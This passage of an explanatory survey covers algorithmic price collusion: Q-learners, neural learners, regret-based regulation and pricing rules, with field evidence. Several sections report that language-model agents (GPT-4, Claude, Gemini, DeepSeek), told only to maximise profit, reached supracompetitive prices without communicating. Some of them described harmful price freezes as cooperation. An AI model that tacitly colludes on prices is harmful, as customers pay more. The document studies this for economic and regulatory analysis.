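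The equilibrium also depends on how far ahead the agents look. Kang shows that, under similar assumptions, agents that only predict the next move and reply to it end up in an equilibrium of the one-round game, so they defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Kang reports that simulations of five games with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, match the theory. In these simulations, the model names the opponent's strategy from a fixed list, and the agent then compares a few candidate replies by simulating them. Because the model is used inside this purpose-built procedure, the results are weaker evidence of how a model would play if it were simply given the rules and asked for its next move.

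### How close are these learners to deployed software?

A pure Q-learner would be too slow for most real markets. If a seller with 15 prices changed its price every hour, it would need at least 141 days to try each of the 3,375 entries in its table once, and it would have to try each many times. If it remembered two rounds of prices instead of one, trying each entry once would take 87 years. A developer would more plausibly train the software in a simulated market, or replace the table with a neural network that generalises from similar situations. Possnig's results allow for estimates with a small, smooth error that never disappears, and such a network may well produce errors of this kind. The theorem for Q-learners assumes exact tables, shrinking steps and agents that all use the same learning method, and rival firms have no reason to meet these conditions.

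If a developer trains an agent in a simulated market and then freezes it, the agent does not learn in the real market. The simulation, including the opponents the developer chose for it, has already determined the agent's rule. Two frozen agents from different developers may never have met during training, and their rules need not form an equilibrium with each other.

Wang and Wu's procedure is best read as a design someone could build, since no ordinary algorithm tests its beliefs and explores in this way. Kang's agents are closer in form to current language-model agents, and Kang cites research suggesting that language models update their beliefs roughly according to Bayes' rule when the environment is stable. But Kang also cites findings that the models' decisions often do not follow from their stated beliefs, and that small changes to a prompt can alter how they play.

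The restriction to agents that start near an equilibrium may matter less for language models than for tables that start with zeros or random numbers. A trained model already has tendencies in its first round, as the largely cooperative models in the earlier 15-round tests did. If later learning makes only small adjustments, such agents may stay near the equilibrium closest to those tendencies. In that case, the developer's choice of training data and prompt will affect the outcome more than the learning rule does.

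## What have pricing algorithms done in simulations and in markets?

Economists who simulate pricing algorithms usually report how much of the possible gain from collusion the sellers capture. They calculate a profit-gain index,

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The competitive profit is what each seller earns in the one-round equilibrium. The monopoly profit is what each earns when all of them charge the prices that maximise their joint profit. The index is therefore 0 under competition and 1 under full collusion. It is negative if prices fall below the competitive level or rise so far above the monopoly level that most customers stop buying.

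Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built the simulated market that many later studies reuse. Its two sellers offer slightly different products, so a seller that charges more than its rival loses some customers but not all. Each unit costs 1 to supply. Each seller earns a profit of about 0.223 per period at the competitive price of about 1.47, and about 0.337 at the monopoly price of about 1.93.

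In this market the index rises faster than the price. If both sellers charge 1.70, halfway between the two benchmarks, each earns about 0.304 and the index is 0.71. Even two sellers that picked prices at random between 1.43 and 1.97, the range that Calvano and colleagues allow, would have an average index of about 0.5. A high index therefore shows that customers are paying more than they would under competition, but it does not show why.

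### Q-learners in a duopoly

Calvano and colleagues let two Q-learners set prices in this market. Each chose from 15 prices, remembered only the last period's prices and used a discount factor of 0.95. Neither had any information about demand, and they could not communicate. They chose at random at first and gradually explored less. In the setting the researchers examine most closely, each learner visited every one of the 3,375 entries in its table about 20 times through exploration alone.

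The researchers varied the speed of learning and the amount of exploration over a grid of 10,000 combinations and ran 1,000 sessions for each. A session ended when neither algorithm's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions reached this point, taking from about 400,000 periods to several million. The average in the middle of the grid was 850,000 periods, or almost a century if prices change hourly.

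The average index was between 0.7 and 0.9 across the grid, and 0.85 in the main setting. It was much lower when collusion should have been difficult or impossible. With a discount factor of 0.35, just below the level of about 0.4 at which grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price, the index fell to 0.16. Algorithms without memory, which cannot punish anyone, also made only modest gains. Some of the remaining index comes from the price grid, since rounding the competitive price up to the next available price gives an index of 0.12.

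Collusion weakened with more sellers but did not disappear. The index was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Part of this drop may reflect poorer learning, because the table grows to about 50,000 entries with three sellers and over 750,000 with four. With more time to explore, three sellers reached an index of about 0.75. Random changes in demand lowered the duopoly's index to between 0.7 and 0.8, depending on the size of the changes. When one seller's costs were half the other's, the index was 0.76, and the less efficient seller gained proportionally more from the high prices.

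### What happens after a forced price cut

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues let the algorithms settle and then forced one of them to cut its price for one period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period. Both algorithms then followed their learned rules again.

The rival responded by cutting its own price, and prices then returned to their old level, in most cases within five to seven periods. For example, if both sellers had settled at 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut reduced the deviator's discounted profit, typically by 3 or 4 per cent.

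After the researchers forced a small price cut, both algorithms went below the imposed price before raising their prices again. Punishment explains this much better than a simple drift back to the old price. The pattern resembles the short punishments in Abreu's penal codes, although it is milder and ends more gradually. Grim trigger never appeared, which fits the earlier point that accidental defections soon end cooperation under it.

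The researchers had both tables, so they could also calculate each algorithm's best reply to the other. In about half of the sessions, both algorithms were playing a best reply along the path that prices followed. In the other sessions they lost little, and the average shortfall over all sessions was 0.2 per cent. The rules very rarely formed a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which would require best replies in all 225 states.

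### Collusion or failed learning?

Economists define collusion as high prices sustained by a scheme of rewards and punishments that deters undercutting. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) adopts a distinction from later work by Calvano and his co-authors, who call collusion genuine if such a scheme supports it and spurious if the algorithms have failed to discover that undercutting pays. Customers pay the same either way, but spurious collusion may not last, because a firm has a reason to replace software that has overlooked a profitable price cut.

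Calvano and colleagues recount that in 2008 Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak studied Q-learners that chose quantities and found that the algorithms produced less than in the one-round equilibrium. Algorithms that had no memory and ignored the future restricted output even more than the others. Because those algorithms could not punish and had no reason to fear punishment, their high prices could hardly be genuine collusion.

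In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) trace such results to what the algorithm learns from each sale. They simulate two sellers of identical goods with a unit cost of 2, whose customers will pay up to 10. The algorithms give no weight to future profit, so the only equilibrium prices are just above cost. An "asynchronous" algorithm updates its profit estimate only for the price it charged. A "synchronous" algorithm also works out what it would have earned at every other price. The synchronous algorithms quickly reached competitive prices, while the asynchronous ones settled far above cost.

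For example, suppose that both sellers charge 8 and share a demand of one unit, so each earns 3. A price of 7.90 would win the whole market and earn 5.90. But if an algorithm last tried 7.90 when its rival was charging 5, it sold nothing and recorded a low value for that price. Nothing leads an asynchronous algorithm to try 7.90 again as long as its recorded value for 8 is higher. A synchronous algorithm calculates that 7.90 would earn 5.90, so it undercuts its rival.

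Asker and colleagues find that random experiments reduce these prices only slightly and are costly. Building in the fact that demand falls when the price rises works much better, and lets the algorithm correct some estimates for prices it did not charge. The researchers expect real pricing software to fall between the two designs, since even a shopkeeper draws conclusions about prices she has not tried.

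Synchronous learners can also reach prices above the competitive level if they remember the last prices and value future profit, though these prices are well below those of asynchronous learners. Some of the increase comes from the threat of lower profits after a defection. But Asker and colleagues compare these algorithms with others that cannot react to past prices, and conclude that much of the gap between learned and competitive prices is unrelated to punishment.

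Chica and colleagues prove that Q-learners can lock in a high price because they never try anything else. In their model, all Q-table entries start at zero and exploration stops at a fixed time. If every seller happens to choose the same high price throughout the exploration phase, the entry for that price grows while the entries for undercutting remain at zero. The sellers then charge the high price forever. The same can happen at the competitive price, so chance determines which price becomes permanent. The proof shows only that the probability of lock-in is positive. With two sellers and 15 prices, its lower bound is at most 1 in 50,625, and it does not establish how often lock-in happens in practice.

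This mechanism does not fit the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues well. The algorithms there tried every price in every state about 20 times while exploring, which reduced the weight of a starting value to about 3 per cent. They also punished forced price cuts, and the index was low when they had no memory, which suggests that much of the collusion was genuine. Asker and colleagues' results apply more directly to software that explores little. They also imply that Calvano and colleagues' index of 0.85 may depend on a way of learning that a competent developer would improve on.

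### Faster learners

Another objection to the Q-learning results is that no firm would wait a century for its software to learn. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) therefore tests a more modern method, soft actor-critic, in the same duopoly. It is related to the actor-critic learners that Possnig studied, but it uses neural networks, so what it learns about one price also changes its estimates for similar prices. It maximises average profit without a discount factor, because a typical one would discount future profits implausibly heavily when periods are short.

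Frick ran 100 simulations of 50,000 periods each, or about six years of hourly price changes. The index ended between 0.1 and 0.6, with a mean of about 0.3. This is much lower than the Q-learners' 0.85, and lower than two sellers would get by pricing at random. Frick then applied the forced-cut test to each seller. At the end of training, 36 per cent of the cuts were unprofitable over the following 100 periods. After an unprofitable cut, prices fell for about one period and then gradually recovered.

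That 36 per cent is weak evidence of how often the sellers learned to collude. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, 41 per cent of the cuts were already unprofitable. A seller at the competitive price should gain nothing by cutting it, even if no rival would punish the cut. The share fell to 29 per cent after 30,000 periods as prices rose, then recovered to 36 per cent after 50,000, with a margin of error of about six or seven percentage points. Frick interprets the recovery as some sellers learning to punish. The pattern fits that reading, but chance could explain much of the difference between the last two figures.

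Frick also finds that most of the profitable cuts gained very little, typically hundredths of a per cent. This is partly because the gain is averaged over many periods. A cut that raises profit by 20 per cent in one period and provokes no reaction adds only 0.2 per cent to the average over 100 periods, but a rival that could repeat it in every period would earn the full 20 per cent. Where a single cut had been unprofitable, Frick repeated it for five periods, and it stayed unprofitable in 83 per cent of cases.

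Another modern method, proximal policy optimisation, raised the index above 0.8 in only about 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly pricing. It did so by charging high prices whatever the rival did, so a rival could have undercut it without being punished. A higher index under one method than another therefore does not mean the sellers have learned a better threat against undercutting.

### Language models as sellers

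Language models need no long training phase in the market because they already have knowledge of prices and competition. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer placed GPT-4 agents in the duopoly of Calvano and colleagues for 300 periods. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that the agents received a plain-language instruction to maximise long-run profit, a record of recent periods and their own short notes. They quickly reached supracompetitive prices without communicating. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt affected how high prices rose, and the agents' notes often expressed concern about starting a price war.

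Lee extends this design to four sellers and tests what happens when they run different models. Lee used small, cheap models from four providers (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a Flash model from DeepSeek) with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. The agents saw the last 20 periods and could write themselves a plan and an insight of up to 40 words each. The prompt did not mention coordination or undercutting. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each combination reported below was run 20 times for 200 periods, and the results come from the last 50 periods of each run. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 periods.

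| Models setting the four prices | Mean index | Mean price | Settled runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
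| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The index can be misleading without prices. In 14 of the 20 GPT-only runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so high that both sellers and customers lost, yet the negative index for the GPT-only markets looks like a sign of fierce competition. In four Gemini-only runs, prices got stuck at 3.00, where each firm earned less than half of the competitive profit. The agents in those runs described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

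Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The collusion index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that chance could easily produce. Mixed markets with Gemini tended to have a lower index than the average of their members' single-model markets, and those with Claude but not Gemini tended to have a higher one. No individual mixture's effect remains significant in Lee's main test after correction for testing seven mixtures, although a second test supports the drop in the market with one of each model.

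Opening prices explain much of the pattern, and they affected final prices more than anything the models learned about their rivals. In every run, each Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and each Claude agent at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which these two models mostly stopped changing them. Markets with Gemini therefore started at higher prices and tended to end at higher prices.

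The model that kept prices high did not gain the most from them. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. This small gap gave each DeepSeek seller an extra profit of more than a quarter of the difference between monopoly and competitive profit. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek always earned more than the other model, and Claude, Gemini and GPT ranked next, in that order. In the market with one agent of each model, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek, although Lee writes that the same order holds there.

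It is doubtful whether threats supported these prices. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut it, Gemini lowered its own price in the next period only 22 per cent of the time, Claude 18 per cent and DeepSeek 31 per cent. A seller that cut its price from the monopoly price of 2.05 to 1.50 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 if its rivals stayed at 2.05. If they seldom responded, it could keep most of that gain. But Lee observed only the price cuts that the models made on their own, so we do not know how the models would react to a large one. Larger models, or the same ones with more reasoning, might also take the opportunity to undercut their rivals.

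### Algorithms that trained apart

Most simulated collusion develops between algorithms that have learned together. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, study firms that train their algorithms separately and then deploy them against unfamiliar opponents. They find that two Q-learners from different training sessions, paired without further learning, can earn less than the competitive profit because each has learned its own way to cooperate and neither recognises the other's signals. Earlier studies that rematched trained algorithms found that collusion faded at first but could return after roughly 40,000 rounds of further learning.

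Luo and colleagues treat the choice of software as a game of its own. They train many policies and sort them by how well each cooperates with its training partner and how well it does against an opponent that plays a best reply to it. In the game, each firm chooses a type of policy and a rule for updating it during play. The researchers simulate many pairings to build a payoff table for these choices, then look for its equilibria.

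In the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation can both sustain cooperation, but only tit-for-tat also protects well against exploitation. In the simulated markets, Q-learning sometimes produced policies that did both well. UCB, a simpler method that favours actions whose payoff might still turn out to be high, cooperated well with its training partner but was often open to exploitation.

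Luo and colleagues found that when both sellers had the same costs, every method they tested, including language models, had at least one equilibrium with a collusive outcome. Firms that choose their software carefully might therefore still end up colluding. But other equilibria may be competitive, and they found no credible threats between pairs of trained policies. Collusion among Q-learners also declined when the sellers had less time to interact or started with lower expectations of cooperation.

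Luo and colleagues found that cost differences between sellers reduced collusion substantially, while Calvano and colleagues' index was still 0.76 when one seller's costs were half the other's. But Calvano and colleagues gave both sellers the same algorithm and let them learn together, whereas Luo and colleagues let each seller choose the software that served it best. Collusion between firms with unequal costs may therefore depend on a shared algorithm that one of them would prefer to abandon.

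For language models, the history before deployment had an effect similar to that of training. Agents with a more collusive record in the preliminary rounds tended to keep colluding, or to restore collusion after an opponent had exploited them. A firm may therefore influence its agent's behaviour as much by giving it a log of past prices as by writing instructions about how to compete.

### Petrol stations and online shops

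The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied how margins, the difference between price and cost, changed as stations adopted pricing software. According to Frick's summary, mean margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors had also adopted it, but did not change significantly when only one station had. The increase was gradual, taking about two years.

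This pattern rules out some harmless explanations. If the software only helped each station judge its own customers better, a single adopter should have benefited too. Chica and colleagues also report that margins did not rise where a station had no competitor. The effect therefore seems to work through competition between stations.

Chica and colleagues point out that the data do not show what the algorithms learned. The stations may have learned to punish price cuts, or the software may have failed to discover that undercutting pays. It may also have followed fixed rules, matching rivals' price cuts so quickly that nobody gained from them. Each of these would raise margins only where several stations used the software. Stations also chose when to adopt it, and those that expected their market to become less competitive may have had more reason to adopt.

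The increase took far fewer pricing periods than learning takes in the simulations, although its slow pace resembles learning. Frick notes that prices at these stations changed about once an hour on average, so two years amount to roughly 17,500 periods, compared with the hundreds of thousands that Q-learners need and Frick's 50,000. David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos found that human sellers in another retail petrol market took a similar time to coordinate, so managers who gradually changed the software's settings could have produced the same trend.

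A one-third increase in margins is large, but we cannot convert it directly into the profit-gain index. In the simulated duopoly, raising both margins by a third above the competitive level would give an index of about 0.5. To calculate the index for petrol stations, we would need to know how customers respond to prices, what the monopoly margin would be, and how competitive the market was before adoption. Without this information, the same increase could represent most of the possible gain from collusion or only a small part of it.

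Studies of online shops vary more in what they measure. Calvano and colleagues cite a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which over a third of the sellers had already automated their pricing in 2015. Lee summarises two later studies. In one, Leon Musolff documented repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. In the other, Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay found that prices rise for all sellers when some can change theirs faster than others. The advantage comes from speed, and the software does not have to learn anything.

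### Where the outcomes fall in the payoff set

The folk theorem allows almost all of these results. In the duopoly of Calvano and colleagues, grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price at a discount factor of about 0.4 or higher, and the algorithms used 0.95. Sellers with that discount factor can sustain practically any expected index from 0 to 1, because a random draw at the start could choose between permanent monopoly pricing and permanent competition. The Q-learners' 0.85 and Frick's 0.3 are both in this range, and the theory would have been equally compatible with them if they had been swapped.

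With four sellers the range is even wider. Lee's agents could charge anything from 0 to 5. If three charged 0, the fourth could earn at most about 0.0006 per period, so its minmax value is practically zero. In the four Gemini-only runs where prices froze at 3.00, each seller earned about 0.034, which is less than half of the competitive profit but well above the minmax value. Sufficiently patient sellers could therefore sustain this outcome in equilibrium. The clearest exceptions are seven of Lee's 220 runs, all with at least two GPT agents, in which the average price ended up below cost. No equilibrium can include such losses forever, because a seller could avoid them by raising its price.

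A payoff inside the set may come from play that is not an equilibrium. In these studies, only Calvano and colleagues had complete rules for both sellers and checked them against every possible reply. In about half of their sessions, neither seller had a better reply on the path of play. Frick's test covers only one kind of price cut, and the rules Lee's agents follow cannot be written as a table.

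Outcomes also vary widely, even among identical algorithms in identical markets. In Calvano and colleagues' main setting, the index had a standard deviation of 0.11 across sessions. The two sellers settled on a common price in only 28 per cent of sessions, and that price ranged from about 1.62 to 1.97. In the rest, they charged different prices or moved through a repeating cycle. One of Frick's simulations ended with a pair of rules that had two resting points. Prices recovered after a small cut but fell to the competitive level for good after a large one.

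Results varied more with language models. The standard deviation of the index was about 0.19 in Lee's Claude-only markets, 0.39 in the Gemini-only ones and 0.64 in the GPT-only ones. But each run changed little after its first 50 periods. In the Gemini-only markets, 99 per cent of the variation was between runs, so watching one market for longer would have revealed almost nothing about the others, including whether they had settled near the monopoly price or at 3.00.

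## Can prices stay high without threats of punishment?

In folk theorems, prices stay high because rivals would punish any seller that undercut them. If economists are right to define collusion by such punishment, high prices without it must be sellers' mistakes. A regulator could then ban retaliation and rely on competition to correct those mistakes. To test this idea, theorists need to describe sellers that pursue profit competently without threatening anyone, and many theorists use regret to do so.

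### Two kinds of regret

Suppose two sellers of the same product, with no costs, each set a whole-number price from 1 to 10 in every round. One customer buys from the cheaper seller, and the sellers split the sale if their prices are equal. The competitive price is 1 or 2, because at any higher shared price either seller would gain by charging 1 less. Now suppose both sellers charge the same price in each of ten rounds, with a price of 10 in three rounds, 5 in four and 2 in three, so that each earns 28 in total.

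A seller's regret is how much more it would have earned, against the same prices from its rival, by changing its own prices according to a fixed rule. External regret considers only rules that charge one price throughout. Swap regret also considers rules that replace each price with a different one:

| Rule | Seller's total | Gain over 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Always charge 9 | 27 | −1 |
| Always charge 4 | 28 | 0 |
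| Charge 9 instead of 10, 4 instead of 5, and 1 instead of 2 | 46 | 18 |

No single price would have earned more than 28, so the seller's external regret is zero. Its swap regret is 18, because it could have undercut its rival whenever both charged 10 or 5.

A no-regret algorithm guarantees that its average external regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game continues, whatever the rivals do. A no-swap-regret algorithm guarantees the same for swap regret, which is stronger because charging one price throughout is a special case of swapping.

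Sellers could repeat these ten rounds forever at an average price of 5.6 without external regret, so the weaker guarantee does not ensure competition. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) describes how one seller can manipulate another's learning algorithm into setting high prices while neither has any lasting external regret.

### Why threats fail against some learners

Regret calculations hold the rival's prices fixed and ignore how the rival would have reacted to a change. Suppose both sellers charge 10 in every round under grim trigger. Each earns 5 per round but would have earned 9 by charging 9 against its rival's actual prices. Each therefore has a regret of 4 per round, even though undercutting would have started a price war. A no-regret learner cannot keep incurring this regret, so it will eventually undercut, however severe the threat.

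If all players have vanishing swap regret, their play approaches the set of correlated equilibria of the one-round game, according to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026). Suppose a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and tells each player only its own part. The draw is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying when the others obey. We can treat the record of play as such a draw. Swap regret is then exactly what a player could gain by disobeying, so when it vanishes for everyone, play can approach only correlated equilibria.

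In the example, these equilibria contain only the prices 1 and 2. A seller that charges the highest price in use can at best split the sale, and a lower price would earn it more. This rules out 10, then 9, and so on down to 3.

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, apply this idea to markets where the sellers' products and costs can differ and demand can change. They illustrate it with two sellers whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2 and whose customers value each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. The equilibrium prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, and the collusive prices are about 0.60 and 0.66. At the collusive prices, either seller could raise its profit by switching to its best reply, the first by about 4 per cent and the second by about 8 per cent, so both have lasting regret. If neither seller has lasting swap regret, average prices must converge to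 the competitive level.

Any seller can meet this standard alone, whatever its rivals do. It also allows harmless correlation. Two hotels that both charge more on weekdays, when business travellers need rooms, have no regret if those are the best prices for each day. (Hartline and colleagues propose auditing sellers for swap regret, which the next section discusses.)

Some recent laws and proposals in the United States aim instead to stop algorithms from exchanging information, even implicitly. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that this would ban the learning algorithms that compete. By their definition, play contains valuable information if a player earns more than it would have earned from any single fixed action. They prove that, for any no-swap-regret algorithm and a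 broad class of opponents, there are games in which play never settles at a correlated equilibrium free of such information. The algorithms get this information from the pattern of play, even if they observe only their own payoffs. But the proof relies on games constructed for this purpose, and the paper cites work in which common learning methods reach Nash equilibria in price competition. The theorem therefore does not show that ordinary competitive pricing requires implicit communication.

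### One learner and a rival that ignores it

The guarantee of competitive prices requires every seller to avoid swap regret. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where only one does. One seller, the learner, uses any no-regret algorithm. The other, the optimiser, looks for a profitable way to price against it. The sellers have identical products and no costs, and customers always buy from the cheaper seller at any price up to 1. The monopoly price is therefore 1, and the competitive price is close to 0.

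Suppose the optimiser picks a price between 0 and 1 at random in each round. It never reacts to the learner's price, so it cannot threaten punishment. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 1/2, so the learner comes to charge 1/2 and earns 1/4. The optimiser makes the sale when its price is below 1/2, which happens half the time and at an average price of 1/4, so it earns 1/8. Customers pay 3/8 on average, far above the competitive price.

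The optimiser can do better by choosing high prices more often. If its price exceeds p with probability c/p, for every p between some number c and 1, the learner earns p × c/p = c at any of these prices. Slightly raising the probability of prices near 1 makes the learner prefer a price just below 1. The optimiser then undercuts the learner in most rounds and earns c ln(1/c) on average, which is greatest when c is 1/e, or about 0.37. Both sellers then earn about 0.37, and customers pay about 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same level numerically for every grid of up to 200 prices that they tested, but have not proved it for all grids.

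If the optimiser undercut the learner every time, it would win the whole market at first, but the learner would soon find that a slightly lower price earned more, and prices would fall. This deters the optimiser as a punishment would, but the learner is only pursuing profit, like any competitor. A ban on threats that covered this reaction would also ban ordinary competition.

Neither seller has much reason to change its algorithm. When the learner has no swap regret, the optimiser can gain almost nothing by replacing its random prices with a more complicated strategy, even one that reacts to the learner. The learner is already playing close to the best reply to those random prices. The two algorithms therefore form an approximate Nash equilibrium. This case is neither genuine collusion, which relies on punishments, nor spurious collusion, which results from a failure to optimise.

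Prices stay well above the competitive level even if the optimiser doesn't find the ideal probabilities. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that it only needs to earn at least as much as random pricing would. If the optimiser averages c per round, it must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of rounds. The learner could have earned at least c²/8 per round by always charging c/2, so a no-regret learner must earn at least about that much. These guarantees are numerically weak. When the optimiser averages 0.37, the learner is guaranteed only 0.017, although it earns 0.37 in the case above.

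The model assumes that each seller sees the probabilities with which its rival chooses prices, that the game is long enough for regret to become negligible, and that customers buy however high prices are. The results extend to a market where the seller with the higher price keeps some customers, provided that most customers are sensitive to price. Weaker no-regret algorithms do not always lead to high prices. Many common ones are mean-based, meaning they rarely choose a price that has clearly done worse on average so far than another. If both sellers use mean-based algorithms in the simple market, prices become competitive.

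The optimiser would fail a regret test. Against a learner that charges 0.98, it could have earned 0.97 by always charging 0.97, so its regret is about 0.6 per round. Researchers disagree about whether the law should require sellers to price well, and the mathematics does not settle the question. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, Jason Hartline favours banning every pricing algorithm that lacks the no-swap-regret property, though he does not consider this case collusion, because collusion requires two parties. Aaron Roth, one of the researchers behind the result, replies that a seller can have regret just by being "kind of dumb", which has not historically been illegal.

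### Choosing rules instead of prices

Firms often choose a pricing rule, such as matching the cheapest competitor, and leave it in place for weeks. In *Pricing with algorithms*, Lamba and Zhuk (2022) study two sellers, each using a rule that sets its price in response to the other seller's current price. Prices adjust almost instantly, so profits depend only on the prices at which the two rules settle. Occasionally, one seller gets a chance to replace its rule and choose new opening prices.

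Suppose two sellers can each charge either a low price or a high price, and the high price is the monopoly price. Each earns 2 if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, that seller earns 3 and the other earns 0. There are four possible rules for a seller: always charge the low price, always charge the high price, match the rival, or do the opposite of the rival.

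If seller A always charges the low price, seller B can do the same and earn 1. B also earns 1 if it adopts the matching rule, which keeps both prices low for now. When A next revises its rule, B will match any price A sets, so A can no longer earn 3 and does best by opening with the high price and earning 2. A also adopts the matching rule, because always charging the high price would let B undercut it later. B's switch to matching therefore leads to the monopoly price at no cost to B.

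Competitive pricing cannot last in this model, whereas in an ordinary repeated game it is an equilibrium however patient the sellers are. Lamba and Zhuk prove that with two standard kinds of profit function, monopoly pricing is the only equilibrium outcome. With other profit functions, there may also be equilibria in which prices alternate, but these are still more profitable than competition. When sellers choose from any finite number of evenly spaced prices, both earn more than the competitive profit, and at least one eventually earns roughly its share of the monopoly profit or more.

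These results apply to Markov perfect equilibria, in which a seller's choice of rule depends only on the rule its rival currently uses. Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, also let sellers take past rules into account. The outcome then depends on β, the discount factor between one revision and the next. In the two-price example, monopoly pricing is still the only outcome at a β of 0.4, but at 0.85 the computed set of equilibrium payoffs is large and includes the competitive payoffs. A seller that revises its rule five times a year, at an interest rate of 5 per cent, has a β of about 0.99, so with realistic patience something like the folk theorem holds again.

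Lamba and Zhuk reject most of these additional equilibria as unrealistic because they need intricate sequences of rules. In one, a seller's switch to matching leads to 13 consecutive choices of the always-low rule, followed by an irregular mixture of always-high and always-low. But simple strategies can also depend on history, as grim trigger does. The prediction of monopoly pricing is therefore no more convincing than the assumption that firms respond only to their rival's current software.

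Price matching also punishes price cuts, even though it needs no agreement or memory. Collusion in the model therefore still involves retaliation, but it lacks the usual legal evidence. Customers might even welcome a promise to match competitors' prices as a sign of strong competition.

### Speed and commitment

Retailers differ in how quickly they can react. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied hourly prices of allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily and two weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10 per cent more than the fastest, and the weekly retailers about 30 per cent more.

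Their model explains this pattern without collusion. A slow retailer knows that a fast one will respond to a low price with a low price of its own before the slow retailer can change its price again. Cutting its price would therefore win the slow retailer few customers, so it charges more. The fast retailer's best reply is a somewhat lower price that is still above the competitive level. In a simulation fitted to the market, average prices were 5 per cent higher and profits 10 per cent higher than under simultaneous pricing.

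The increase is much larger when the fast firm can also commit to a rule. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, pair such a firm with a rival that cares only about profit in the current period and so cannot take part in ordinary collusion. In their example, the competitive price is 1 and the price that maximises joint profit is 2. The algorithmic firm's price comes first in each pair:

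| | No commitment | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|
| No speed advantage | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.14, 1.05 |
| Instant reaction | 1.05, 1.14 | 1.93, 2.15 |

With both advantages, the algorithm charges 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15. If the rival charges anything else, the algorithm immediately switches to whichever price is then most profitable for its owner. The rival's best alternative is 1.14, which would earn it 0.76 per period, the same as 2.15 does. The rival therefore has no reason to charge less than 2.15, but it earns hardly more than its competitive profit of 0.75. The algorithm's owner earns 1.21, compared with 1 under collusion. Customers are worse off than they would be under collusion.

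This equilibrium relies on a threat, but only one firm has to make it, and the other need not understand it. Suppose the algorithm always matches the price of a rival that knows nothing about the algorithm and moves its own price in whichever direction raises its profit. In the same market, the rival loses few customers when it raises its price, because the algorithm's price rises too, so the rival's price gradually climbs to 2. If the algorithm charges 92 per cent of the rival's price instead, the rival's price settles at about 1.72. The algorithmic firm charges 1.59 and earns about 1.07, more than its share under collusion. Limiting how quickly one seller can react to another would affect both cases, but forbidding agreements would not.

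In these models of pricing rules, competition is no longer an equilibrium, so a small set of equilibria can be worse for customers than the vast set that a folk theorem allows. But the set is small partly because Brown and MacKay fix the form of the punishment and assume a short-sighted rival. With other punishments or a patient rival, there may again be many equilibria.

### People among the algorithms

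Few markets have only software setting prices. In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) study what happens when a person replaces one of N pricing agents. The N agents' strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, with a market price as high as the monopoly price of 1. The person uses a no-regret rule, and the remaining agents keep their strategies. As before, the products are identical and the seller with the lowest price gets the customer.

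Suppose ten agents charge 1 and earn 0.1 each. Since their strategies form an equilibrium, a person who replaces one of them can earn no more than about 0.1. If that person has no regret, no fixed price would have earned them noticeably more. For example, always charging 0.5 would have earned at most about 0.1, so the other sellers' lowest price was above 0.5 in at most about a fifth of rounds. The same reasoning limits how often the market price can exceed any other level.

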